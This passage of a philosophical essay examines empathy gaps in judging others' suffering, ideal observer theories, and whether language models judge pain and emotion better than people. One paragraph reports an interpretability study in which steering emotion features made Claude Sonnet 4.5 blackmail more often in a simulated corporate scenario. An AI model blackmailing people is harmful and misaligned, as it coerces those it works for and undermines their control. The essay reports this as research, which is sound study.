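Those who asked about everything got more than twice as many answers exactly right as those who imagined. This is hardly surprising, and Eyal and colleagues compare it to asking a teacher for the answers before an exam. More surprisingly, the groups' estimates of how many answers they had right differed so little that the differences could be due to chance. *Through a looking glass darkly* also concludes that people seem largely unable to tell when they are using an effective method. So an official who feels sure about the second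 night awake may still need to ask.

People who had discussed half the statements with their partner improved only on that half, because the statements had little to do with one another. Even those who had discussed all 20 got fewer than half exactly right, since they still had to turn a spoken answer into a number. An official who hears that the second night was unbearable has the same difficulty.

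Other people's reports can also help someone predict their own feelings. In a 2009 study by Gilbert and colleagues, participants predicted their reactions to an unfamiliar event either from details of the event or from the report of someone who had experienced it. They predicted more accurately from the report, but tended to believe the details would help them more. An official may likewise study a precise description of an interrogation method instead of listening to someone who has undergone it.

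The most direct evidence on pain comes from the doctors and nurses who watched the shoulder patients. Knowing the patients' own ratings made the clinicians' estimates more accurate, but the estimates were still well below those ratings.

The mug studies suggest why people resist such answers. When an agent's offer was too low and the sale fell through, both sides thought greed was a more likely explanation for the other's behaviour (5.34 on a seven-point scale) than the effect of owning or not owning a mug (4.17). *Egocentric empathy gaps in social interaction and exchange* (Dunning, Van Boven and Loewenstein, 2001) describes how such misunderstandings lead to enmity. A judge who expects a pain rating of 4 and hears 8 may similarly conclude that the sufferer is lying, so an empathy gap can make people distrust the information that would correct it.

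### When the answer is doubtful or missing

Some sufferers do have reasons to exaggerate, but their reports can still be useful. Suppose half of all prisoners kept awake for 48 hours suffer severely, that all of these say so, and that 40% of the others falsely say so too. The probability that a prisoner who claims severe suffering is telling the truth is then

$$\frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.4} \approx 0.71.$$

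The claim has raised the official's estimate from 50% to 71%, even though many prisoners lie. It would be uninformative only if prisoners who hadn't suffered severely made it as often as those who had. The official could also ask people with nothing to gain, such as former prisoners whose cases are closed.

An honest answer can mislead if the question is about the future. Van Boven and colleagues cite a study in which cancer patients' will to live rose and fell with passing pain, depression and anxiety. A patient in severe pain can say better than anyone how bad the pain is now. But a doctor who asks whether that patient wants to go on living should probably ask again once the pain has eased.

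Infants and some patients with brain injuries can't answer. Their carers have to go by crying, grimacing and other behaviour, and by what other people say about the same injury or procedure. Relying on other people's reports assumes that the patient's experience is like theirs, and the patient can't say if it isn't. Relatives who try to speak for the patient tend to ask what they themselves would want, which brings back the errors that asking the patient was supposed to avoid. An earlier statement of the patient's wishes is better evidence, but it is often vague or incomplete, and a patient who wrote it while healthy may have overestimated how bad disability would be.

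People can also use statistics instead of imagining how others feel or asking them. In another study by Van Boven, Loewenstein and Dunning, agents tried to buy mugs from five owners in turn and learned each owner's lowest price after making an offer. By the fifth round, their offers nearly matched the owners' prices. When trading began in a different object, the offers fell back to their starting level, because the agents had learned the price of a mug but not that owning something raises the price people want for it.

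That might be enough for an official who only ever rules on sleep deprivation. But good figures on how people rate a second night awake wouldn't help with judging a cold cell, and an average can be badly wrong about someone unusually frail. Figures on pain also come from people's own reports, and two people who both rate their pain an 8 may not be in the same amount of pain.

### Knowing about the bias

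Warning the official about the gap may not help much. In the first mug study, 28 of the 61 students had learned from a lecture and their reading that ownership makes people value things more, and the lecture had described an almost identical mug experiment. Their guesses about the other group's price were off by $1.54 on average, compared with $1.17 among students who hadn't studied the effect. The difference could be due to chance, but judging from the published statistics, the lesson is unlikely to have reduced the error by more than about 35 cents.

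Van Boven and colleagues didn't check how much the students remembered, and a lecture earlier in the term is weaker than a reminder at the moment of judgement. But carelessness doesn't seem to explain the errors, since a $2 reward for an accurate guess made no reliable difference in the second study. No experiment seems to have tested whether warning people about empathy gaps changes their estimates of someone else's pain.

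Specific information about a situation may help more than a general warning that one's estimate is probably wrong. People who reflected on a harassed job applicant's likely motives learned something about the situation, and they predicted their own behaviour more realistically.

Even an official who took the warning seriously wouldn't know how much to add. In the projection bias formula, if the official feels no discomfort and predicts a severity of $p$, the corrected figure is

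$$\frac{p}{1 - \alpha}.$$

A prediction of 4 out of 10 becomes 5.7 with an $\alpha$ of 0.3 and 7.4 with an $\alpha$ of 0.46. Both values of $\alpha$ come from earlier studies, and the difference could easily change a ruling on severe suffering.

Other studies imply even larger errors. In the first two mug studies, buyers' and owners' estimates of the other group's price moved about 61% of the way from their own price to the correct one. When Van Boven and colleagues repeated the experiment with 76 students, using chocolate bars and highlighter pens, the estimates moved only 3% to 22% of the way. Buyers of chocolate would pay $1.06 and thought owners would want $1.11, but owners wanted $2.52. A correction based on those results would raise the official's 4 far above the top of the scale. For lasting disability, the correction should usually be downward.

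### What imagination is still good for

Asking people what they feel and using statistics improve accuracy most, and neither requires the judge to imagine a feeling. Feeling a sample of the experience can help if the sample matches the experience and the judge still feels it when judging, but a misleading sample may increase sympathy while making the judgement worse. Telling judges to imagine the feeling does the least for accuracy.

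Taking another person's perspective does affect how people treat each other. In research that Eyal and colleagues review, people who do this feel more empathy and more similarity to the other person, and in some negotiations they cooperate better. Dyke, Noble and colleagues argue in *Empathy for the Partner Eliminates the Endowment Effect* that empathy can also remove the gap between what owners ask and what buyers offer. If so, owners or buyers have become more accommodating, but not necessarily better at guessing each other's price.

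Imagination may also prompt people to use what they already know. Eyal and colleagues suggest that a politician who thinks about citizens' perspectives might remember to consider their known views before proposing a policy. In the experiments, everyone had to predict something about another person, so even participants without the instruction were already thinking about someone else's mind. Outside the laboratory, an official can sign an order without wondering what the second night is like. Trying to imagine it might not give the official a good estimate, but it could prompt them to ask.

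## Whether human imagination meets the ideal observer's standard

After a prisoner tells an official how bad the second night was, the official still has to decide what follows from the answer. Under ideal observer theories, the standard for that decision is how a fully informed, impartial judge would react if he could imagine every party's experience. The evidence on empathy gaps could be used to argue that nobody meets this standard.

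1. An ideal observer represents every party's experience at its true strength.
2. Calm people systematically fail to do so.
3. People in a hot state see one kind of suffering better, but the state distorts their judgement in other ways.
4. So no ordinary human state meets the standard.

The conclusion is probably true, but the second premise is too broad, and the conclusion weakens the theory less than it may seem to.

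### Firth's conditions

Kawall calls Firth's "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" (1952) perhaps the best-known explicit defence of an ideal observer theory. Firth gave his observer five characteristics and made him normal in other respects. The observer is *omniscient* about non-ethical facts and *omnipercipient*, which means he can imagine those facts as vividly as if he were perceiving them. He is *disinterested*, so he has no stake in any particular person doing well, himself included. He is also *dispassionate*, and he is *consistent*, so he reacts the same way whenever he considers the same act. Firth didn't require him to be kind or just, because defining right and wrong by the reactions of a good person would be circular.

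Firth added omnipercipience because people sometimes disqualify themselves as judges when they can't imagine some of the relevant facts. But someone can imagine a pain vividly and still imagine it as worse than it is, so the first premise also needs omniscience. Firth's observer knows all the non-ethical facts, including how much the second night hurts.

These conditions help separate the two biases that McDonnell and colleagues found in rulings on torture. A comfortable official who underestimates sleeplessness falls short of omnipercipience. An official who reads the definition of torture more narrowly because his own country is under threat isn't disinterested, and making him feel what the prisoner feels wouldn't correct that. McDonnell and colleagues point out that he raises the threshold for calling something torture at exactly the times when torture is most likely.

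### Can a judge be calm and imagine vividly?

EPFL's online summary of the theory uses a formula that goes back to the philosopher Richard Brandt. Under this formula, saying that one thing is better than another means that anyone who was fully informed, vividly imaginative, impartial, "in a calm frame of mind and otherwise normal" would prefer the first. If Loewenstein is right that people can hardly represent a strong feeling when they don't have it, no human being can be both as calm and as vividly imaginative as the formula requires.

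Firth's version is less demanding than the word "dispassionate" suggests. He meant that the observer is incapable of emotions such as jealousy, self-love and personal hatred, which are "directed towards particular individuals as such". The observer can still pity the prisoner for suffering, provided he would pity anyone who suffered as much. He breaks the condition if he pities the prisoner for being his cousin and wouldn't pity a stranger in the same state.

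If the condition excluded all strong feeling, the observer would have to know exactly how bad pain is while feeling no distress. That isn't contradictory, since a mind unlike ours might manage it, but people apparently can't. Firth's definition excludes only feelings about particular individuals, so his observer can dread the second night as much as the prisoner does, and the two conditions are compatible.

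Feeling another person's state fully and staying dispassionate still conflict in practice, because self-love is among the emotions Firth says a dispassionate observer lacks. Loewenstein's passengers fought over the oxygen masks while knowing exactly how frightened the others were. If intense fear or pain makes people care mostly about themselves, a judge who feels the prisoner's state at full strength will probably stop being dispassionate, even in Firth's narrow sense.

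Imagining how another person feels, rather than how you would feel in their place, may avoid some of this. Batson and colleagues found that people who imagine the feelings of someone in need mostly report warm, sympathetic feelings, while those who imagine themselves in that position also feel a good deal of distress themselves. In one of Batson's experiments, participants divided two tasks, one much more attractive than the other, between themselves and a partner. Of those given no instruction, 75% took the better task for themselves, and imagining themselves in the partner's place made no difference. Among those who imagined the partner's feelings, only 42% took it.

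Imagining oneself in the other's place sometimes helps. In a second experiment, participants would earn raffle tickets and their partner would get nothing, unless they chose an equal split. Of those who imagined being the partner, 83% chose the split, compared with 38% of those given no instruction. Perhaps imagining helped here because participants could share the tickets, whereas only one person could have the better task.

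So a judge can feel sympathy without much distress. But these experiments measured generosity, not accuracy, and Batson warns that sympathy for one person can lead to unfair treatment of others. If a judge sympathises with the prisoner because he has just spent an hour picturing him, but does not sympathise with a stranger in an equally bad position, the judge's feeling is again about a particular individual.

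Rankin (2010), in *A Substantive Revision to Firth's Ideal Observer Theory*, argues that the ideal judge should be passionate, partly because passion motivates people to act. She is revising a related theory by Jonathan Harrison, who wanted the judge to be dispassionate. But motivation seems to me separate from correctness. If an unmoved official correctly rules that the interrogators must stop, his lack of passion doesn't make the ruling worse, as long as somebody enforces it.

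### Do calm people always get it wrong?

The second premise is true of only some judgements. The comfortable participants in the interrogation experiments underestimated the cold, and rested workers overestimated how willing tired workers would be to continue. But the teammates in the Cyberball experiment judged a player's hurt about right on average without being excluded themselves.

Calm people also err in the other direction. In three studies reported in *Empathic forecasting*, Pollmann and Finkenauer found that people overestimated how much an emotional event would affect somebody else. They did so for both friends and strangers, even when they had other sources of information. The impact bias therefore isn't limited to predictions about one's own feelings.

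A more defensible premise is that calm people often underestimate how strongly a hot state affects someone at the time and overestimate how long the misery lasts. This premise still supports the conclusion, since Firth's observer makes neither mistake. But it means an official can't get closer to the ideal simply by raising every estimate.

The premise also concerns only what people do, not what they could do. Some philosophers go further and hold that nobody can know what a vastly different experience is like. Kind (2021), in *Bridging the Divide*, finds the case for this weaker than people usually assume. One argument for it comes from Thomas Nagel, who thought that humans can't imagine being a bat because imagination draws on one's own experience, and humans experience nothing like echolocation. He thought the same barrier could exist between two people, such as himself and someone deaf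 and blind from birth. But Kind points out that he also thought people can often take up another person's point of view, though less successfully the more that person differs from them.

Kind calls it *imaginative scaffolding* when people draw on experiences they have had to imagine ones they haven't. An official who has had a few late nights has something to build on. But the evidence on craving shows that relevant experience isn't enough, because smokers who had just had a cigarette had thousands of cravings to build on and still underestimated the next one. They couldn't recover the strength of an experience they knew well, which is a different barrier from the lack of experience that Nagel describes. They may need a different remedy, such as reading what they wrote down while craving.

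### Why a suffering judge doesn't meet the standard either

Most of the evidence for the third premise has already come up. Exhaustion and pain narrow attention, and the tired students who were kinder to the mother in the shop may have thought too little about the cashier she abused. A less obvious problem arises whenever a judge must weigh two people against each other.

Suppose an hour's sleep is worth 8 to the exhausted prisoner and 2 to a rested guard, who would have to give up an hour of his own sleep to let the prisoner sleep safely. The true difference is 6. Under the projection bias formula with $\alpha = 0.4$, a rested judge values the guard's hour correctly but the prisoner's at $0.6 \times 8 + 0.4 \times 2 = 5.6$. An exhausted judge values the prisoner's hour correctly but the guard's at $0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times 8 = 4.4$. Both judges therefore estimate the difference at 3.6.

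The numbers don't matter. Whatever state $s'$ the judge is in, it adds the same amount, $\alpha\,u(c, s')$, to both estimates and drops out of the comparison:

$$\tilde{u}(c, s_1 \mid s') - \tilde{u}(c, s_2 \mid s') = (1 - \alpha)\,[u(c, s_1) - u(c, s_2)].$$

On this simple model, being in pain helps a judge decide whether someone's pain passes a fixed threshold, as the law on torture requires, but not how much more one person needs something than another. The model assumes the bias is equally strong in both directions. If calm people project more than suffering people do, as some of the food studies suggest, the exhausted judge would do somewhat better at the comparison, though still not well.

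A judge in any one state will therefore be wrong about somebody, unless everyone in the case shares that state. A panel of judges in different states might do better if each estimated only what they were currently feeling. But one of them would then have to combine the estimates, relying on the others' reports.

### Whether the hot state or the cold state has authority

Nordgren and colleagues call judgements made in pain more valid than judgements made in comfort. That is reasonable for estimates of how much something hurts. How cold people feel in a Chicago winter is a matter of fact, and participants with an arm in ice water estimated it more accurately, even if they did so by projecting their own feelings rather than through insight.

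Choices are harder to judge. Van Boven and colleagues concede that when people's preferences about the end of life depend on their state, the gap doesn't show which preference is correct. During attacks of pain, a patient may want to die, and between them he may want to live. In the morning he may underestimate the pain of the night before, and at night he may be unable to take seriously how much he will enjoy a visit from his daughter. Both preferences could result from empathy gaps, so finding a gap doesn't settle which one his doctors should follow.

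An ideal observer theorist can answer that neither state has authority, because only a judge who represents both at full strength does. This is a good answer both to people who think suffering always confers authority and to people who think calm does. But even an observer who knows exactly how strong the wish to die is at night and how strong the wish to live is in the morning still has to react to the two together, and omniscience and omnipercipience don't determine how. He could add up the hours spent in each state, but that already assumes a moral view about how a life should be weighed, and many people would reject it.

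The woman who declines anaesthesia in advance and then asks for it during labour is an easier case, because her earlier choice may have rested partly on a mistaken forecast of the pain. The prisoner who betrays a friend for an hour's sleep is also an easier case, but here the doubtful choice is the one made under strain. We can learn from his exhaustion how much he needed the sleep without concluding that the betrayal was a good choice.

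### When vividness misleads

In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), the philosopher Allan Gibbard objected to the assumption that imagining facts more vividly makes a person's reactions more trustworthy. He was criticising Brandt's proposal that a desire is rational if it survives repeated, vivid attention to the relevant facts. Someone who vividly pictured what goes on inside people's bodies as they eat might lose all desire to dine in company, but that wouldn't make wanting to have dinner with friends irrational. Although the facts are true, picturing them vividly has given them more influence than they should have.

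Some apparent cases of this are actually omissions, as when healthy people picture dialysis mainly as the machine. Psychologists call this the focalizing illusion. Kind, in *Book Symposium*, describes it as focusing on the central features of a situation and ignoring the rest, which gives an inaccurate picture of the central features too. Firth's observer wouldn't make this mistake, because he would imagine the patient's whole week as vividly as the machine. A defender of the theory can therefore say that the problem is too little vividness, not too much.

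That reply doesn't work for Gibbard's diner, who could picture the conversation, the food and the friendship as vividly as the digestion and still feel sick. Surgery is a more serious case. An observer who vividly perceives an operation perceives both the opened body and the patient's later relief, and if he is otherwise a normal human being, his disgust may outweigh his relief. Making him immune to disgust would help, but a theorist would need a reason to remove disgust and keep the horror that makes him condemn torture. The obvious reason is that horror is an appropriate reaction to torture but disgust isn't an appropriate one to surgery. But that is a moral judgement, and moral judgements were supposed to come from the observer's reactions.

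I think this is the most serious of the objections to the theory that concern imagination. It would apply even if nobody had an empathy gap. It also affects how an official should prepare, because photographs of a bloody but minor wound may move him more than a file on a man who stood for 40 hours, even though the standing man suffered far more.

### Adam Smith and the decency of not groaning

Smith insisted that we can learn what our brother on the rack feels only through imagination, but he didn't think we learn much that way. In a chapter of *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* on feelings that arise from the body, he observed that people share very little of another person's hunger or physical pain. Readers of the journal of a siege can share the fear and distress of the starving, but they don't become hungry. He noticed that toothache and gout, though extremely painful, attract little sympathy,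 while a dangerous illness that hardly hurts attracts a great deal. He also thought that losing a leg was a more real calamity than losing a mistress, but that a tragedy about a lost leg would be ridiculous.

His explanation resembles Loewenstein's. We can easily share someone's fear or disappointment through imagination, because those feelings themselves come from imagination, but we can't reproduce the state of another person's body that way. He thought this held for one's own past as well, writing that "nothing is so soon forgot as pain."

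But Smith's conclusion was very different from that of modern psychologists. He thought a feeling is proper when an impartial spectator can go along with it. Sufferers want the relief of sympathy, but spectators can't feel the pain as strongly, so sufferers must lower what they express until spectators can share it. This is why he admired people who endure torture without groaning and thought it bad manners to eat ravenously, however hungry one is. Spectators must also try to picture every detail of the sufferer's distress, but Smith expected them to fall short. The gap therefore helps set Smith's standard of propriety, whereas Firth's theory would treat it as a departure from the ideal observer's standard.

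Smith's description of manners is partly right. Patients do play down pain in front of doctors, perhaps partly because they know how little of it others can share. But this custom has a drawback that Smith didn't dwell on. If sufferers show less pain to suit spectators, spectators see less pain than there is and may expect even less next time. The American GP doubted patients who reported a ten while sitting calmly, but those patients were behaving as Smith recommended.

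Propriety is only one part of Smith's theory. Whether the prisoner should groan is a different question from whether the interrogators wronged him, which for Smith depends largely on whether a spectator can share the prisoner's resentment. This distinction only partly protects the ruling from the empathy gap, because a spectator who barely shares the prisoner's pain may also find his anger excessive. A defender of Smith could reply that the impartial spectator is better informed than any actual bystander. But the more we improve the spectator, the less reason he has to expect the prisoner to keep quiet, and the more he resembles Firth's observer.

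### Hare's claim about knowing another's suffering

The Oxford moral philosopher R. M. Hare had his own version of the ideal observer, which he called the archangel. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), he argued that I can't fully know what someone's suffering is like for him unless I now want, just as strongly as he does, that it should end if I were in his position with his preferences. If the prisoner wants the night to end, and I don't mind at all whether the same happens to me in his place, then on Hare's view I don't really know how he feels.

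To make a moral judgement, the official imagines himself in each party's place and acquires a preference matching that party's about what should happen to him there. Because a moral judgement must apply equally whichever position he occupies, he then weighs these preferences as if they were all his own.

In this procedure, an empathy gap leads the judge to get the strength of someone's preference wrong. Suppose the prisoner's wish to sleep has a strength of 8 and the interrogators' wish to continue has a strength of 5. An accurate judge acquires preferences of 8 and 5, and stops the interrogation. A rested official who acquires a preference of only 4 on the prisoner's behalf will wrongly let it continue, even though he reasons impartially at every step.

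The evidence fits Hare's view in one respect. People who underestimated a state usually also lacked a matching preference about it. For example, satisfied opioid patients set too low a price on the extra dose they would want when craving. On his account, these patients didn't fully know what craving would be like, although they had been through it many times.

The claim is hard to test further, because whenever someone has accurate information but no matching preference, Hare can say that their knowledge isn't full. For example, the clinicians who saw the shoulder patients' own ratings might know the pain and fail to care enough, or they might not know it. The experiment can't show which is true, because the answer depends on how Hare defines knowledge.

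People born without the ability to feel pain rated familiar injuries much as others do. Presumably one of them could also sincerely prefer that, if he had an ordinary nervous system, his tooth not be drilled without anaesthetic. If so, someone can have a matching preference without ever having felt the pain, and vivid imagination is perhaps only one way of acquiring it. Hare would have to say either that such a person knows the pain or that his preference can't be quite strong enough.

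The sufferer's preference may also be a poor guide. An exhausted prisoner might trade years of freedom for an hour's sleep, and someone who imagined his state perfectly would want the same trade for himself in that position. Hare's answer is to count the preferences people would have if they were prudent. But a prudent prisoner would have to give proper weight to the years in prison, and doing so relies on the same imagination that caused the problem, because he has to picture those years while only sleep seems to matter.

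### Maibom on failed forecasts

In "Knowing Me, Knowing You: Failure to Forecast and the Empathic Imagination", the philosopher Heidi Maibom uses such errors to question how imagination works. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Knowledge Through Imagination*, a review of the collection the essay appeared in, she argues that people often make mistakes because they simulate others, and that this is a reason to look for an alternative to *offline simulation theory*. On that theory, I predict what you will do by running your situation through my own decision-making, without acting on the result, and then attributing that result to you. This process closely resembles the first step of the dual judgment model.

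A simulationist can reply that the process of simulation works and only its inputs are wrong. A rested official takes into account the facts about the prisoner's night but not the exhaustion, so he reaches the answer a rested man would give. This could well be what happens, and the reply may succeed in defending simulation as an explanation of how people think. It is less useful for defending imagination as a source of knowledge, because the official has no way to supply the missing input and usually doesn't notice that it is missing.

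In a more hopeful essay in the same volume, Timothy Williamson suggests that people can use imagination to work out whether they would succeed at something if they tried. That seems right for many practical tasks, such as judging whether a sofa will fit through a door. But the students who thought they would dance on stage for $5 were also imagining what they would do, and far fewer agreed when the offer was real. Imagination apparently works better for practical tasks than for frightening situations, and someone who has learned to trust it on ordinary tasks may trust it too far on emotional ones.

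In later work on perspective taking, Maibom mainly advises people to learn the common pitfalls that psychologists have identified. According to Kind, Maibom says less than one might want about how people can get better at it. The mug experiment also gives a reason for caution, since a lecture on the endowment effect didn't make students noticeably better at guessing each other's prices.

Maibom also doubts that people need to imagine others' feelings to understand the most basic moral rules. Autistic people often find it hard to work out what others think and feel, but she argues that they fully understand that killing and hurting people is wrong, and they are no more likely than other people to do it. If she is right, nobody has to imagine the second night awake to understand that torture is wrong. An official needs to estimate how bad that night is only because treatment must be severe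 enough to count as torture under the law.

### An ideal that nobody reaches

Defenders of ideal observer theories can reply that a theory about what makes a moral judgement correct isn't refuted because people fall short of it, just as the lack of a perfect clock doesn't show that there is no correct time. This reply is sound, and research on empathy gaps depends on a similar assumption that there is a correct answer. Nordgren and colleagues could judge the people in warm water wrong only by taking the experience of the people outside as the standard, and Firth would have used the same standard.

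The reply defends the theory as an account of what makes moral judgments correct, but not as a method for making them. Firth used the observer mainly to analyse what moral statements mean, whereas Brandt also wanted a way to test moral attitudes. To apply such a test, people have to imagine how the observer would react, and the evidence calls their ability to do this into question.

An official who gets closer to the ideal observer in one respect can make a worse ruling as a result. Suppose two people suffer at 8 and 10, and the official estimates 5 and 6. He underestimates both but knows who is worse off. If he then imagines the first person's suffering exactly right, his estimates become 8 and 6, and he will help the wrong person, even though his total error has fallen from 7 points to 4. A judge who hears one victim at length and reads a line about another is in this position.

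Hare thought people should usually follow fairly simple principles rather than try to reason like archangels, because in the middle of a case they are short of time and information, and easily persuade themselves of what suits them. He wanted them to choose these principles in calmer moments, thinking as much like the archangel as they can. A flat ban on keeping prisoners awake for more than a day would be one such principle. Whoever writes it will probably be as rested as the official, but has time to consult people who have gone without sleep and doctors who have treated them.

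Imagination can still suggest particular questions, such as whether the prisoner was afraid of what would happen if he dozed off, even if the imagined feeling doesn't have the right strength.

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young thought even this much imagining could be risky. In a passage Kind quotes, Young recommends starting by assuming that one can't see things from the other person's perspective, and waiting to learn by listening. Someone who thinks he already understands may listen less and become defensive when corrected. Kind doesn't think that believing one can imagine another's experience has to be arrogant or disrespectful. Whether it is arrogant probably depends on how the official responds when he rates the second night a 4 and the prisoner rates it an 8. If he treats his rating as a guess he made while rested, he can revise it a long way toward the prisoner's.

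## Whether an AI without sympathetic imagination is a worse judge

Suppose the official gives the prisoner's file to a *large language model*, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which learns patterns from large amounts of text and uses them to write answers. The model has never gone without sleep, so it can't recall how tiredness feels. The research on empathy gaps suggests an argument that this matters less than it appears to. The model seems a worse judge than the official if, as Adam Smith thought, only imagination can give us any idea of what the man on the rack suffers.

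1. People judge another person's suffering largely by imagining themselves in it.
2. What they imagine depends on their own bodily state, so they make predictable mistakes.
3. A system with no bodily state has none to project.
4. So a system that can't judge in this way loses less than it would if the method were reliable.

An AI without sympathetic imagination lacks a method that can mislead, but it may have nothing better to use, so it isn't necessarily an accurate judge. Still, the loss in accuracy may be small. Telling people to imagine being someone else didn't make them more accurate in Eyal and colleagues' experiments. People born unable to feel pain also rate familiar injuries much as others do.

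The third premise assumes that an AI system has no experiences that could distort its judgement, which is disputed. Researchers at Anthropic found 171 internal patterns in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represent emotion concepts. When they strengthened the pattern for desperation and suppressed the one for calm, the model's rate of blackmail in a simulated corporate scenario rose from 22% to 72%. The opposite change reduced it to zero. They concluded that Claude has "functional emotions", but did not claim that it feels anything.

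Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, reply that Claude has learned to represent emotions, which is different from having them. Fear in a person narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and they see no such changes in Claude. They think an AI would need this kind of change in how it processes information to have emotions, but not a body or conscious feelings. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) adds that language models do not report pain states that researchers inject into them. That is weak evidence either way, because a system could fail to report a state it has or report one it doesn't.

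For this comparison, we assume that AI systems feel nothing. If they do have something like fear or pain, they might project it onto others, as people do.

### Estimating pain from what patients write

No published study seems to have tested whether language models make the same mistakes as comfortable people on the cases from empathy-gap research, such as the lost hikers or the offer of $5 to dance. The closest substitute is a study of patients who were living with the pain they described.

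In *Exploring the Capacity of Large Language Models*, Amidei, Nieto and colleagues (2025) gave an early 2024 version of GPT-4 written accounts by 43 people with fibromyalgia, a condition that causes chronic pain, and asked it to rate the severity of each person's pain and suffering from 0 to 10. Two pain specialists had rated the same accounts, and the patients had completed a questionnaire about how the illness had affected them over the past week.

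GPT-4's ratings averaged about 8.1, compared with 7.4 and 7.3 for the specialists. Its ratings correlated with the patients' questionnaires at 0.36 or 0.43, depending on a setting that controls how random its answers are, compared with 0.41 for the specialists. These correlations are all modest, since 0.4 accounts for only 16% of the variation, and they are imprecise because there were only 43 patients. But the specialists' experience of having a body gave them no visible advantage over GPT-4.

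Amidei and colleagues say that GPT-4 tended to overestimate pain slightly, but they mean relative to the specialists' ratings. Professionals usually rate pain lower than patients do, so GPT-4 may have been closer to what the patients would have said. The study can't show whether it was, because the questionnaire also covers daily activities and is scored from 0 to 100, so its scores aren't comparable with a rating out of 10.

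GPT-4 also had a lot of help from the patients. One had written that the pain used to be 8 or 9 but had fallen to 3 or 4, and GPT-4 rated its severity as 4. Other accounts may reveal much less. In *Assessing Pain Catastrophizing Through Free-Text Responses*, four language models scored how far chronic pain patients' writing showed catastrophizing, roughly the habit of dwelling on pain and expecting the worst. The models' scores agreed strongly with human raters' scores but had no significant relation to the pain intensity patients reported. The models weren't asked to estimate intensity, but the result suggests that someone's writing can show how they think about their pain without showing how much it hurts.

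### Recognising emotions

Language models do much better on tests of general knowledge about emotions. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (2025), Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro gave six models five standard tests. In one question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker has to say whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The models answered an average of 81% of the questions correctly, compared with 56% for people in the original validation studies. Every model, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3, scored more than one standard deviation above the human average.

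Some of the questions and answers are publicly available, so the models may have seen them in training. That probably doesn't fully explain their scores, because they scored 86% on a test of managing one's own emotions that has copyrighted questions. ChatGPT-4 could also write new tests that people found about as difficult as the originals.

But the tests don't show that the models can tell what a real person feels. Alfonso is fictional, and the correct answer comes from a theory about which situations cause which emotions. Most of the questions ask which emotion someone feels or what they should do about it, not how strongly they feel it. A model could answer every question correctly and still rate the prisoner's second night at 4 when he would rate it at 8.

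Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, compared models' judgments of people's emotions with those people's own reports. They collected 729 social media posts from 123 people, who marked which of 27 emotions each of their posts expressed, or marked it as neutral. Five language models then labelled the same posts, as did human readers who either matched the author in age group, sex and race or differed on at least two of these. The last column of the table combines the first two measures into one score, where 1 is perfect.

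| Who labelled the posts | Author's emotions they found | Their labels that matched the author's | Combined score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Language models | 50% | 38% | 0.40 |
| Readers similar to the author | 29% | 38% | 0.32 |
| Readers different from the author | 24% | 36% | 0.28 |

The models found far more of the authors' emotions than human readers did, but they still missed half. Most of the models' labels were wrong, and they were right about as often as the readers' labels. For grief and sadness, readers who resembled the author did as well as the models or better. This gives some support to the idea that a person's own experience helps them recognize painful emotions in others.

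The post writers' own labels may not be fully accurate either. Some posts were up to a year old, so their writers were recalling the emotion from a different state, and an empathy gap could have affected their labels. Li and colleagues also asked only which emotions a post expressed, not how strong they were.

### Race and sex in pain treatment

A system without a body could still discount some people's suffering because of who they are. Doctors wrote much of what language models learn about medicine, and *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) reviews extensive evidence that doctors treat some groups' pain less well. In one emergency department study, 45% of women received an opioid compared with 56% of men, although their pain scores were similar. Researchers found that GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early language models, also recommended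 different treatment depending on the patient's race and sex.

Young and Matthews tested 17 newer models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on six cases of acute pain, and most of them on 50 more cases written by a clinician. They changed only the patient's race and sex, which they either stated or implied with a name such as Emily Walsh or Jamal Washington. None of the 1,386 comparisons with a white man in the same case showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. All differences in estimated pain fell within the margin that counted as zero, which was one point out of ten.

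The results for opioids are less certain. In the first part of the research, the true differences could have been as large as about 20 percentage points. The models also answered in a rigid format with a single prompt, and a conversation with a patient might bring out biases that this format doesn't.

The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's race or sex. Depending on the model and its settings, the same white male patients received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses. So a hospital's choice of software could affect its patients more than a doctor's mood would. A model that underestimated everyone's pain by three points would still pass this test, because the test measures equal treatment and not accuracy.

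Other details in a file may matter more than race. Young and Matthews describe research in which one sentence of stigmatising language made models recommend less aggressive treatment. In another study they describe, a history of mental illness, homelessness or drug use harmfully changed patients' priority in emergency care. Interrogators who describe a prisoner as manipulative could influence a model much as the warning about faking influenced the doctors and nurses who watched the shoulder patients.

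### What distress in a prompt does

A model doesn't get hungry, but its answers depend on everything in its *prompt*, the text it responds to. Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues (2023), in *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias*, found that anxiety-inducing text raised models' scores on an anxiety questionnaire and increased their bias on a test that covered racism and ageism. More anxious text produced more bias. The effect on judgement resembles that of a hot state, whether or not the models felt anything.

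Newer models still respond to emotional wording. Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, added an emotion to short accounts of people's actions, such as "feeling joy" before a statement about buying a puppy from a breeder. Seven models rated how acceptable each action was from 1 to 7. Positive emotions mostly raised the ratings and negative ones lowered them. In the most sensitive model, the average shifts reached 1.21 points up and 1.15 points down. On a set of claims about what people deserve, the added emotion reversed how reasonable and unreasonable claims ranked against each other in up to 20% of cases. Human raters showed no such systematic shifts.

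Larger models were less sensitive, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash changed their ratings relatively little. Some shifts may also be reasonable. Remorse made actions seem more acceptable, for example, and many people judge someone who regrets an action less harshly. Other shifts are not reasonable, since joy at buying a puppy doesn't make the purchase more ethical.

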